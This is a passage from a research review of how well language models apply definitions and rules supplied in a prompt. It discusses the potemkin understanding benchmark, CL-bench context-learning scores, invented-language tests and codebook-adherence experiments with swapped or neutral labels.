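Failure rates varied widely between subjects. When the models had to construct games, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time, and GPT-4o failed on seven of nine concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote examples of psychological biases.

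Some of the game-theory failures may have little to do with whether the model understands the concept. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. One prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with a set number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no number used twice. A person who understands the concept could easily get this wrong on the first try, and the models got one try per concept.

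The psychological questions have a different weakness, which is that experts may disagree about the answers. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, misclassified only 9% of the game-theory examples but 41% of the Reddit posts. Three psychologists may well split two to one on whether a stranger on Reddit is "catastrophizing", and a majority label conceals the split. One editing question in *Potemkin Understanding*, Stanford AIMS Lab's archive of the benchmark's questions and answers, describes a woman who is upset that her husband won't try the cake she baked. The models had to supply one line showing that she did not have the IKEA effect, the tendency to overvalue things one has made oneself. "Honestly, it wasn't a very good cake" might work. The archive records no correct answer from any model, but it isn't obvious how many people would answer correctly either.

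### Adding correct uses to the exam

Teachers rarely rely on a definition alone, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated a harder exam, in which a model had to define the concept and classify up to four examples correctly. They counted a model that passed as understanding the concept if it then answered ten more classification questions correctly, and they left out models that did no better than chance. The average on this measure was 0.19 when the exam required only a definition and 0.40 when it also required four correct classifications.

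They call the gain modest, but ten out of ten is a severe standard. A model with a 91% chance of getting each question right, independently, would meet it just under 40% of the time. Four yes-or-no questions are also a weak filter, since one guesser in 16 would get them all right. Given both facts, a doubling seems like decent evidence that correct use predicts further correct use better than a definition does, though it also shows that four easy questions can establish only a little.

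### Models that reject their own answers

A model could fail these tasks because its idea of the concept is consistent but slightly wrong, or because it has no consistent idea of the concept. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) write five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether its own text was an instance of the concept.

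GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its texts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 30%. The average was 11%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself about as often as random guessing would. The models trained to reason at length did much better, with o3-mini at under 2% and DeepSeek-R1 at 2%.

Those low figures call for some caution because it can be easy for a model to agree with its earlier answer. In the items that Stanford AIMS Lab stores, the model sees its whole earlier reply, which often begins with words like "here's a non-example", so it could get the answer from the label without checking the example. A model can also agree with an example that is wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrated the pseudocertainty effect, the mistake of treating a conditional outcome as certain, with two games that supposedly offered the same 25% chance of a prize, but the second game gave a 75% chance.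 Claude accepted its own example anyway, which counts as a success on the benchmark.

The second procedure for finding potemkins works without human graders:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five new questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, and also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error in it.
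4. In separate queries, it grades the answers. Rejecting its own answer counts as a potemkin, and so does accepting the version with the error.

The potemkin rate was 0.62, again doubled, so 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

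Mancoridis and colleagues describe this rate as a lower bound. If the model rejects a wrong answer, it misunderstood the concept when it answered. If it rejects a right one, as with the cousins, it misunderstood the concept when it graded. The procedure also misses wrong answers that the model then approves. But this reasoning depends on every unexpected grade coming from a misunderstanding. When a model tries to insert a subtle error, its answer may still be correct, and grading that answer properly then counts as a failure. The grading prompt also requires completely correct reasoning, so a slip in arithmetic can count against an answer as much as a conceptual mistake.

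o3-mini almost never contradicted itself in the first procedure but gave an unexpected grade 33% of the time in the second. This may be partly because the first procedure leaves the label visible, while the second requires the model to find a hidden error.

### Would people do any better?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that no human would fail in this way, pointing out that students often memorize definitions they can't apply. Feynman's students in Rio, for example, could define Brewster's angle perfectly but couldn't use the definition. If people can define a concept without understanding it, then a model that can define a concept but not use it isn't necessarily failing in an inhuman way.

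Another criticism in the post is that the study has no human baseline, which is a serious gap. Mancoridis and colleagues give selected examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but without human scores on the same tasks, nobody can tell how much of the 27% or 40% comes from awkward questions and disputable labels. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models, which seems likely for rhymes but less so for payoff tables.

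The third complaint is that doubling the error rates inflates them. For classification, the doubling is at least explained and easy to undo. But the post halves all three columns, although only the classification rates were doubled, so it understates the errors in generation and editing. DeepSeek-R1's error rate for editing literary examples was 0.58, or seven wrong answers out of twelve. If that figure had been doubled, the model would have given three and a half wrong answers, which is impossible.

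There is also some evidence that people and models fail alike on other tasks. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect led people and models to make similar errors. That experiment didn't involve definitions, so it can't show that people also produce potemkins, but it does weaken the assumption that model errors have a wholly different structure from human ones.

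Despite these objections, a correct definition is still weak evidence of how a model will handle a case. Whether or not people have the same problem, the models defined nearly every concept correctly and still made many mistakes when applying them.

### Separate mechanisms for explaining and doing

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept the finding but object to the image of an empty facade. They argue that in people, the abilities to explain a task, carry it out and spot errors in it tend to go together, so a good explanation is reasonable evidence of the other abilities. In a language model, different circuits may support these abilities, and nothing guarantees that they work together.

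Their clearest example is addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining two pathways, one that estimated the answer at about 92 and another that found that its last digit was 5. When researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That is a correct way to add, but it isn't how the model had reached its answer.

On this view, GPT-4o's choice of "soft" doesn't prove that it lacked a grasp of rhyme, since it could explain the scheme and recognise the error. The part of the network that could have found a rhyme may have been inactive or misapplied, or other mechanisms may have outweighed it. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of models that failed at balancing parentheses, in which amplifying the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

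This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that the model understands nothing. But it does little to help a user who has only the model's output, because even on this view a model that explains a concept correctly may still misuse it.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) also attributes the gap to separate pathways for explanation and execution, but treats it as a fundamental limitation of the architecture. If that were right, newer models with the same architecture should show much the same gap.

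### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap between defining a concept and using it correctly has probably narrowed for the best models, but there seems to be no published rerun of the potemkin benchmark on a model from 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab has answers from 11 models, the newest from early 2025, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still relies on the original result. Evidence that the gap has narrowed therefore has to come from other tests.

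*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compares two generations of small OpenAI models in a game where competing sellers choose where to locate. Across five ways of prompting, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in 19% to 33% of cases but carried it out only once in 135. GPT-5-mini was no better at describing the strategy, but it carried it out in 7% to 26% of cases. In its best condition, GPT-5-mini described and carried out the right strategy equally often, at 26%, and the paper's text treats the gap between the two as closed. The paper's table still shows a gap of 15% there, apparently because the cases the model described correctly were not always the ones it played correctly. Equal averages can hide this mismatch, so a tester should compare definition and use concept by concept.

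*InvestPhilBench* (2026) tests models on investment methods they know from training, such as Warren Buffett's. These are closer to the frameworks a user might paste into a prompt. Models could describe the checks an investment has to pass, but were worse at applying them in order and at stopping when one failed. Weaker models scored much lower on application than on description. Current frontier models instead show a subtler divergence between two of the benchmark's measures.

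Tests of word meaning also suggest progress. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) concludes that faulty test labels are now the bottleneck when models match words in context to dictionary senses. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), GPT-6 Astra follows a redefinition stated in its prompt on 99.8% of items, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does so on only 63.0%.

Models that use extended reasoning can still accept false definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice when a definition has lost an essential phrase. In 78 cases, two reasoning models both accepted a false definition that at least one model without extended reasoning rejected. Sometimes they filled in the missing condition while reasoning, and sometimes they identified the problem but accepted the definition anyway. A model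 can therefore be unreliable in judging a concept's definition as well as in using the concept.

This evidence makes a fixed architectural limit look doubtful, and the 2025 rates are a poor guide to what a frontier model does now. They are an even poorer guide to how models use frameworks supplied in a prompt. GPT-4o had to rely on its training both to define a haiku and to write one, and in that training the definition and the usage agree. A model with the BFRS codebook in its context window can look up the definition of "riot" while it answers, which should help, but that definition conflicts with the word's usual meaning. The potemkin rates can't show whether the access or the conflict matters more.

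## How well do models apply rules they have met only in the prompt?

In tests published between February and July 2026, language models without extra help completed at most about a quarter of long tasks governed by unfamiliar rules. One of the best models still met about three-quarters of the separate requirements in those tasks. Models have often done much better on shorter tests with a single rule or policy, and much of the difference comes from how the tests work.

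### CL-bench

The potemkin study tested concepts that models had learned in training. CL-bench, which Dou and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, tests rules and facts that a model can get only from its prompt. Domain experts wrote 500 contexts, such as manuals, rulebooks and sets of experimental data, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Each context took about 20 hours of work. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000. In about half of the tasks, the model has to build on the solution to an earlier one.

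One context is the technical manual of a drone delivery system called SkyNet Logistics. The model has to turn an operator's requests into code, using only functions in the manual, and refuse anything unsafe. In one task, the operator wants hazardous material delivered urgently in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with "force_launch_override", a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro noticed this and refused. But its safe alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace, and it never filled in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements, so it failed the task.

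The experts made the material new in three ways. They invented some of it, including a fictional country's legal system, with its own precedents, and a programming language with its own syntax. They altered real material, such as a mathematical definition or a historical event. They also used material too recent or obscure to appear much in training data, such as the manual for a newly released product.

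The altered material is most like the riot rule. A changed definition can supply cases where the prompt's rule and the model's default give different answers, so the model's answer suggests which one it used. But the model may have no default answer about an invented country's laws, and then a wrong answer shows only that it made some mistake.

To check that the tasks depend on their contexts, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a random sample of 1,000 tasks with the contexts removed. It solved 0.9%. A model relying on general knowledge or lucky guesses would therefore almost never solve a task, so a success with the context is strong evidence that the context affected the answer.

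The 0.9% shows that nearly every task needs its context for something, but not that every requirement works as a discriminating case. A model solves a CL-bench task only if it meets every requirement. Suppose that general knowledge is enough for fifteen of a task's sixteen requirements, and the last is to include a warning label that appears only in the manual. Without the manual, the model fails the task every time, even though the other fifteen requirements don't test whether it can use the manual.

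### The launch results

When CL-bench launched, ten models, all with their reasoning modes on, solved an average of 17.2% of its tasks. The table also gives their scores on rule systems, the category that most resembles a framework in a prompt.

| Model | All tasks solved | Rule-system tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 17.2% |
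| o3 | 17.8% | 17.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 17.0% |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.8% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor. Dou and colleagues report that it lost track of causal reasoning in long contexts and often broke explicit constraints in the material.

The rule-system category has 566 tasks about game mechanics, mathematical formalisms, programming syntax, technical standards and regulations. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on mathematical formalisms.

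CL-bench also has tasks on giving legal advice, in a different category from its regulation tasks, and models did much worse on the advice tasks. For Qwen 3 Max the gap was more than 25 percentage points. A regulation task mostly requires the model to find an explicit provision and apply it, whereas an advice task requires it to identify the relevant parties and weigh the evidence before it can apply any legal principle. That is the same kind of work as recognising that the Rangers are a state force, and much of the difficulty seems to lie in it.

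Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could contain several. For GPT-5.1, 55.3% of the failed answers ignored something relevant in the context, 61.5% used the context wrongly and 35.3% broke a formatting instruction. Refusals were rare. The weaker of the ten models tended to ignore the context more, but for every model between 60% and 66% of failures involved misusing it.

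Dou and colleagues take this to mean that stronger models are better at attending to the context but still struggle to apply it. That reading fits the shares, but they are shares of failures, and stronger models fail less. GPT-5.1, the stronger model, misused the context less often than Doubao 1.6 (about 47% of all tasks against 55%), though the gap in ignoring it was wider (42% against 57%).

### Later scores

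Scores published since CL-bench's launch are not dramatically higher than the launch scores. ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page lists 20.8% for its own Seed2.0 Pro, 16.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 14.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. ByteDance classes CL-bench under "instruction following", whereas Dou and colleagues insist that context learning goes well beyond that. The highest of the later scores is 28.14%, which GPT-5.1 reached with a procedure described below.

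Small models can improve with training. *Context-CoT* (2026) reports that training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on worked reasoning grounded in a context raised its score from 9.06% to 12.85%. Training it on the answers alone raised it only slightly.

The Tencent and Fudan team followed up in April with *CL-bench Life* (2026), which replaces manuals and rulebooks with group chats, private notes, bank statements and workout logs. GPT-5.4 solved the most tasks, 19.3%, and the average of ten models was 13.8%. Without the contexts, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7%. These tasks are less relevant to frameworks, because the difficulty is often in piecing together what happened. In group chats, for example, the most common error was confusion about who had authority or responsibility. *CLBench-V* extends the idea to prompts with images, and the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

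Tencent also trains its own models. It reports on its *Hy3 preview* page that it built both benchmarks from its own business scenarios, and that its new model has made solid gains in context learning. A company can easily train towards a test it designed, even without using the test questions. But Dou and colleagues say they finalised the original data after the HY 2.0 models came out, so those models can't have trained on it.

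The CL-bench and CL-bench Life scores in this section are for models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the frontier models of December.

### What all-or-nothing scoring hides

The research group Epoch AI, which charts results from CL-bench's public leaderboard, describes CL-bench as a test of whether a model can absorb new knowledge from its context and reason with it. Each task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. A failed task could mean either that the model never took in the rules or that it took them in and then slipped once in a long answer.

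A model can meet nearly every requirement and still fail many tasks. Suppose it meets each requirement with the same probability, independently of the others. With 16.6 requirements per task, a model that meets 95% of them would complete 43% of tasks, and one that meets 98% would complete 72%.

A model's failures to meet requirements aren't independent. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort met 76.01% of all requirements and solved 22.55% of tasks. If its misses had been independent, it would have solved only about 1%. Some answers must have missed many requirements while others met them all.

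Zhong and colleagues' totals don't really support their description of most of the failures as near misses. GPT-5.1 missed about 7,600 requirements in about 1,470 failed tasks, or roughly five per task. It failed 281 tasks, about a fifth of the failures, by a single requirement, and missed about six on average in the rest. Missing one requirement out of 17 looks like a slip, but missing six suggests that the model got something more important wrong, or that one early mistake caused failures in everything that depended on it.

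Zhong and colleagues divided the requirements into two types. "Content" requirements concern which facts or conclusions an answer states, and "specification" requirements concern whether it follows the context's own rules about form, procedure and checking. In their example, a model has to find anomalies in a stream of events, and its 40,000-token context includes a rule that the log must contain the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever a reserved event number is skipped. A model that spots the missing number but leaves out the flag meets the content requirement but fails the specification requirement.

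Specifications made up 55.4% of all requirements but 75.3% of the single requirements on which those 281 tasks failed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that specifications are a key bottleneck. They may well be, but GPT-5.1 wasn't noticeably worse at them overall. Its weighted average pass rate across the eight kinds of specification they list is about 77%, slightly above its rate for all requirements. Otherwise good answers seem to fail mostly on specifications. *ContextGuard* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which a model follows the main line of reasoning but fails because of a few scattered requirements.

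The distinction also doesn't separate slips from failures to absorb the framework. A rule about when to raise a warning is as much a part of a framework as a definition is. The largest group of specifications covers validation checks and edge cases, and the riot rule's exception for repeated clashes would fit there too.

Zhong and colleagues tried a remedy in which the model first lists all the requirements it can find in the context. It then answers with the list in view, checks its draft against the list and repairs any violations. It never sees the graders' requirements. GPT-5.1's lists covered 94.4% of those requirements, with contradictions in less than 0.5%, yet its score rose only from 22.55% to 28.14%. Gemini 3 Pro gained about as much, from 16.14% to 22.31%.

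GPT-5.1 could state nearly all of the specifications when asked to look for them, but it still failed most of the tasks, even with the list in front of it. The list did help, whereas a list shuffled in from elsewhere pushed the score below the starting point, and general self-criticism with the same amount of computing brought no gain. None of twelve existing methods, including several for retrieving the relevant parts of a long text, beat giving the model the whole context by more than a point. That counts against the idea that the model failed because it couldn't find the right passage.

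Other evidence also suggests that many failures are partial. In *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.4 passes about 77% of tasks if an answer needs to meet only 60% of the requirements, compared with 19% if it has to meet them all. When the researchers ran a sample of 50 tasks repeatedly, GPT-5.4 was much less likely to succeed four times in a row than once. A model that solves a task in one run and fails it in another can evidently apply the rules, but not reliably.

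Newer models show a similar gap between partly and fully correct answers. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% on 615 questions under standard scoring and 50.9% under a stricter rule called Complete Answer scoring. The questions don't test supplied frameworks, but the results show how much a stricter scoring rule can lower the same model's score.

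All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. GPT-5.1 graded the answers on CL-bench, and when annotators checked 100 of its verdicts, its accuracy was above 90%. Even if it judged 99% of the requirements correctly, it would still reject about 15% of perfect answers, because it checks each answer against nearly 17 requirements on average and one wrong judgment is enough to fail a perfect answer.

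There is no human baseline. Dou and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote the contexts can't be fair test subjects, and other people may lack the background to follow them. A careful professional given an afternoon might meet every requirement in 90% of the tasks, or in only 50%, since people forget requirements too. Without a baseline, we can't tell from the 23.7% figure how far models fall short of a competent person.

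### Invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, and many people now use it to mean that language models only recombine familiar patterns of words. Zimmerman and colleagues test a strong version of this claim, that a model's behaviour depends only on which symbols tend to follow or accompany which others.

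Their prompts describe an invented language in plain English and give no examples of it. The descriptions combine features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so a correct answer looks wrong compared with ordinary text. In a made-up example much simpler than theirs, a language might put the verb first and say every noun twice, so that "The dog sees a bird" becomes "Sees dog dog bird bird." Hardly anyone has written a sentence like that, so a model that relied only on familiar word sequences would be unlikely to produce it.

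This is a strict form of extension. Unlike the word-ending tests with wugs, it gives the model no sample sentence to copy, and the model's default answer, in ordinary English, is incorrect.

The researchers report on three families of rules. In the first, translation, the model has to change a text's form almost beyond recognition while preserving the relationships in it, and the researchers compare the result with an answer key. The second compares merely exposing a model to something in the prompt with telling the model to use it. This is a useful control because chat models readily pick up a user's nouns, and a model that was only echoing its prompt should treat the two cases alike. The third tests whether a model can follow an instruction to be irrelevant despite the usual tendency for words with related meanings to appear together.

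Zimmerman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen, which they counted as two models because they ran it with thinking mode on and off. Each of the five models produced 50 independent outputs for every rule. Nearly every rule had three wordings, which the researchers assigned at random, so a result is unlikely to depend on a particular wording.

Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. But the models differed widely, and one of the two translation rules was harder than the other. Llama moved less in the predicted direction than the others, as might be expected of a model without instruction training. The researchers chose the models for different reasons, such as OLMo for its openness and GPT-4o for its expected performance, and they warn against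 using the results to compare architectures or sizes.

They conclude that the strong parrot claim is false, because the content of the instructions explains the outputs better than surface statistics do. They don't conclude that the models understand as people do or reason in general, and they don't identify the internal representations involved. They stress that ordinary word patterns still constrain what the models write.

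An exact match to a complicated answer key is very unlikely by luck, so it is good evidence that a description in a prompt can govern what a model writes. Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately argued only that this can happen, and a handful of clear successes is enough to show that. But a user who wants to know whether a model will follow a framework in the next twenty cases needs a success rate. A shift in the predicted direction doesn't provide that rate, because a model can shift a long way towards a rule and still break it in most sentences.

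### Ethical policies and invented statutes

Two studies from 2023 used frameworks more like those that people actually paste into prompts, and reached opposite results.

In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, Abhinav Rao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT models moral dilemmas and an ethical policy for resolving them. One was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must choose whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The policies drew on different schools of ethics and ranged from abstract to specific. A policy that puts the wife's life first should lead to a different verdict from one that puts the law first. GPT-4 almost always reached the verdict that the policy called for, but the models leaned towards the values of Western and English-speaking societies.

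That leaning is a default answer showing through, so the policies that go against it make the better tests.

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues first asked GPT-3 questions based on real US tax law and found that it had an imperfect memory of the actual statutes. They then wrote simple artificial statutes that it couldn't have seen in training, so it had only the text in the prompt to work from. GPT-3 still did badly on straightforward questions about them.

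GPT-3 and GPT-4 are long out of date. CL-bench's tasks on regulations are a partial successor to the statute test, although not all of their rules are invented. GPT-5.1 scored over 40% on these tasks, with much longer texts and stricter marking than GPT-3 faced, so this is almost certainly a large improvement. A model that met every requirement on CL-bench as reliably as GPT-6 Astra follows a redefined term (99.8% of the time) would solve about 97% of the tasks. It is unclear whether any current model could do this, because a redefinition stated in a short prompt is much easier to keep track of than a rule buried in a manual.

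### Why the results differ

If models can follow the grammar of a language that nobody speaks, why do they forget to request airspace for a drone?

How well a model applies a rule depends partly on how prominent the rule is. In the invented-language test, the description is the point of the prompt, and in the dilemmas, the policy comes with an instruction to decide by it, so the model is applying the rule on request. Much of CL-bench tests whether the model applies rules unasked. Zhong and colleagues found that only 23.3% of the specifications could be inferred from the user's question, while 95.5% could be traced to the task or its context. The operator who wants a drone launched doesn't mention airspace, so the model has to recall the airspace rules in the manual. This is harder than applying a rule on request, and closer to what a user wants an hour after pasting in a framework.

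Length matters as well. Most models on CL-bench solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but only 5% to 10% of those above 32,000. GPT-5.1 held up best at that length, with 16.2%. The scores for short contexts are the better guide to something the size of the BFRS codebook. (Long contexts probably also come with more complicated tasks, so length itself may not be the whole cause. In *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.4 did best on the longest ones.)

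Nearly all the studies above supply a rule and ask the model to apply it. About a tenth of CL-bench's tasks instead supply data or a simulated environment and leave the model to work out the underlying pattern, and the average on these tasks falls to 11.8%. Failing to find a law in a table of measurements isn't evidence that a model can't apply a written one.

A short framework with a clearly named operation is therefore closer to the ethical policies than to the average CL-bench task, and a user can reasonably expect better results with it than CL-bench's headline scores. Those scores are more relevant to a 60-page manual full of exceptions. Having the model list the manual's requirements before it answers is an easy way to recover some of the lost performance.

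## Do correct answers on new cases come from the supplied definitions?

Correct answers on new cases come only partly from the supplied definitions, at least in the small open models that researchers have audited most closely. Those models usually failed to follow a definition that conflicted with the ordinary meaning of its label. Newer models respond more clearly to changes in a definition, but there seem to be no published results for frontier models on the strictest codebook tests.

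### Other ways to reach the right label

A model that labels a fight between rival student groups as a "riot" may have used the BFRS definition or only the everyday meaning of the word. If the prompt includes labelled examples, the model may instead have copied the label of a similar report.

Cases where a label's definition and its ordinary meaning give different answers can show which one the model is using, but a real codebook supplies few of them because codebook writers mostly choose labels that fit. Auditors therefore create the conflict themselves by changing the label, the definition or the examples while keeping the report the same, then check which of these the model's answer matches.

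A wrong answer can be just as hard to interpret. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, point out that the codebook may be unclear or the answer key mistaken. They cite a codebook for sorting politicians' statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it or shifts blame. Coders who trained together on it reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The text apparently left out some of what the original team knew, and a model given only that text can't follow the missing rules.

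### Seven tests of a codebook

Halterman and Keith designed seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook and ran them on the BFRS codebook.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Legal labels | Return only labels that the codebook contains |
| Definition recovery | Give the right label for a definition quoted from the codebook |
| Codebook examples | Give the right label for an example quoted from the codebook |
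| Order | Give the same answers when the categories appear in a different order |
| Exclusion | Apply an added exception where it holds, and nowhere else |
| Neutral labels | Classify reports when the names are placeholders such as LABEL_1 |
| Swapped labels | Classify reports by the definitions when the names have traded places |

Definition recovery and the codebook examples are tests of recall, since the answer is in the prompt word for word. Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B all did well on these and on returning legal labels. A fourth model, OLMo-7B, did so badly that Halterman and Keith dropped it. The order of the categories affected all four models.

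Halterman and Keith then gave the last three tests to Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both did poorly on exclusion, and both classified news reports less accurately with neutral or swapped labels than with the original ones. The models could match a quoted definition to its label, but they relied on the label's name when classifying reports.

Mistral-7B's other results are consistent with this. Its score mostly fell as Halterman and Keith removed parts of the codebook, but it rose when they removed the definitions after the clarifications and examples, leaving only the names. Its individual answers also show signs of shortcuts. In a codebook for party manifestos, the entry for support of welfare says that the category excludes education, but Mistral-7B still put a sentence about education funding there, adding "or EDUCATION_POSITIVE" in brackets. It also answered "rally" for a report on a US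 protest that fitted the definition of a demonstration but had the word "rally" in its first sentence.

### The elephant test

For the exclusion test, Halterman and Keith added a note to a category in the codebook: "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant." To the report they added the sentence "And we also support elephants." Each addition can be present or absent, which gives four versions of the same case. For a report of a riot, the right answers are:

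| Note in the codebook | Elephant sentence in the report | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Riot |
| No | Yes | Riot |
| Yes | No | Riot |
| Yes | Yes | Anything except riot |

A model passes only if it answers all four versions correctly. A model that ignores the note will answer "riot" every time and fail the last version. One that avoids "riot" whenever an elephant is mentioned, with or without the note, will fail the second. One that avoids "riot" whenever the prompt contains any important-looking note will fail the third.

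The rule makes a good test because nothing in a model's training connects elephants with the definition of a riot. A model that answers all four versions correctly has therefore almost certainly used the note. The note is also clear and doesn't require the model to call anything by the wrong name.

The exclusion test has two weaknesses. It is informative only when a model can classify the original report correctly, and these models often couldn't. With the unmodified codebook, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.57 and Mistral-7B 0.53 on weighted F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Many of their failures on the exclusion test must therefore be ordinary misclassifications. The second weakness is that even a careful human coder might hesitate to say that a report "discusses an elephant" because someone has added a sentence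 in support of elephants.

### Moving the definitions to other labels

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a more detailed version of the swap. They moved every definition in a codebook to a different label, so the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination". If the model then labels a riot "assassination", it has followed the supplied definition, and if it answers "riot", it has kept the original meaning. Definition adherence is the share of answers that follow the supplied definition.

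The texts came from three datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared: reports of US protests from the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), the BFRS reports, and sentences from party manifestos. Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset under ten different rearrangements.

| Dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
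| CCC | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| BFRS | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

These adherence figures are close to chance. A model that picked labels at random would match the moved definition 12.5% of the time with the eight CCC labels, about 8% with the twelve BFRS labels, and about 2% with the 49 manifesto labels.

Moving the definitions did change Mistral-7B's answers, though, so the model wasn't simply ignoring them. It scored about 0.55 on BFRS with the codebook intact, but after the move it kept the original label for only 21% of reports. Most of its answers now matched neither the original label nor the moved definition, so the definitions evidently influenced its answers without determining them.

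Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, did somewhat better. With a smaller sample of 200 texts per dataset and only one rearrangement, it followed the definition for 24.5% of the texts in both CCC and BFRS. It still kept the original label about twice as often, and it didn't follow the definition for any of the manifesto sentences.

Mishra and colleagues also further trained (fine-tuned) Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on texts with human labels. This improved both models' accuracy under the original codebook on all three datasets. But when the researchers moved the definitions, the models kept the original label more often than before fine-tuning, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Adherence rose reliably in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B on manifestos. On CCC it fell for both models.

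This is to be expected, because every training example paired a text with its original label and nothing rewarded the model for reading the definition. It still matters to a research team that fine-tunes a model on old data and later revises its codebook. The team would see better accuracy, but its model would be more likely to keep applying the old categories.

### Neutral names and swapped names

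*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative comparison between neutral and swapped labels. The paper is about political event coding, in which a coder records what one actor did to another. The codebook has 15 categories, and the distinctions between them can be fine. For example, an activist's hunger strike against the security forces is labelled "threaten" if the activist announces it, "protest" if the activist carries it out, and "yield" if the activist ends it after negotiations.

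The definitions helped. Across four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average score was 0.457 when the prompt gave only the names of the categories. It rose to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. (These are macro-F1 scores, which give every category equal weight.)

He and his colleagues then replaced the category names with placeholders such as "LABEL_7". The models scored 0.566 with the short codebook and 0.519 with the fuller one, compared with an accuracy of about 0.61 with the real names. They scored only 0.152 when the prompt had one labelled example per category but no full definitions. The placeholders have no everyday meaning, so the models must have got most of their correct answers from the codebook's entries.

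When the names were swapped, the scores fell to 0.105 and 0.081. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the second score only to 0.152. In one case, the codebook listed the definition of a threat under "aid". Given a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, the model answered "threaten" instead of "aid".

He and colleagues caution that the swap can't separate the effect of a familiar word from that of contradictory instructions. They changed the name at the head of each entry but left the rest of the prompt as it was. Under the general instruction, for instance, convicting and arresting someone still counted as "coerce", and some definitions still mentioned other categories by their old names. A model could therefore give an old label by following the prompt.

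The same study shows that average accuracy can stay nearly constant even when many individual answers change. Reversing the order of the entries in the fuller codebook changed 21.2% of the models' answers, but average accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625.

### What the examples contribute

Users often put labelled examples in a prompt alongside the definitions. A common method is to find the labelled texts most similar to the new one and insert them with their labels. When Mishra and colleagues did this with 20 examples per report, Mistral-7B's score on BFRS rose from 0.548 to 0.774. On manifestos, 8 examples raised the model's score from 0.404 to 0.551.

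To find out how much of this gain required a language model, they ran a nearest-neighbour lookup on the same examples. The lookup gives a new text the most common label among the examples retrieved for it. Without using any definitions, it recovered 88% of the gain on one portion of the BFRS data, 93% on another, and 74% and 75% on manifestos. The gain on CCC was too small for a meaningful percentage. The lookup's task was easy on BFRS because, on average, about three-quarters of the examples retrieved for a report shared one label.

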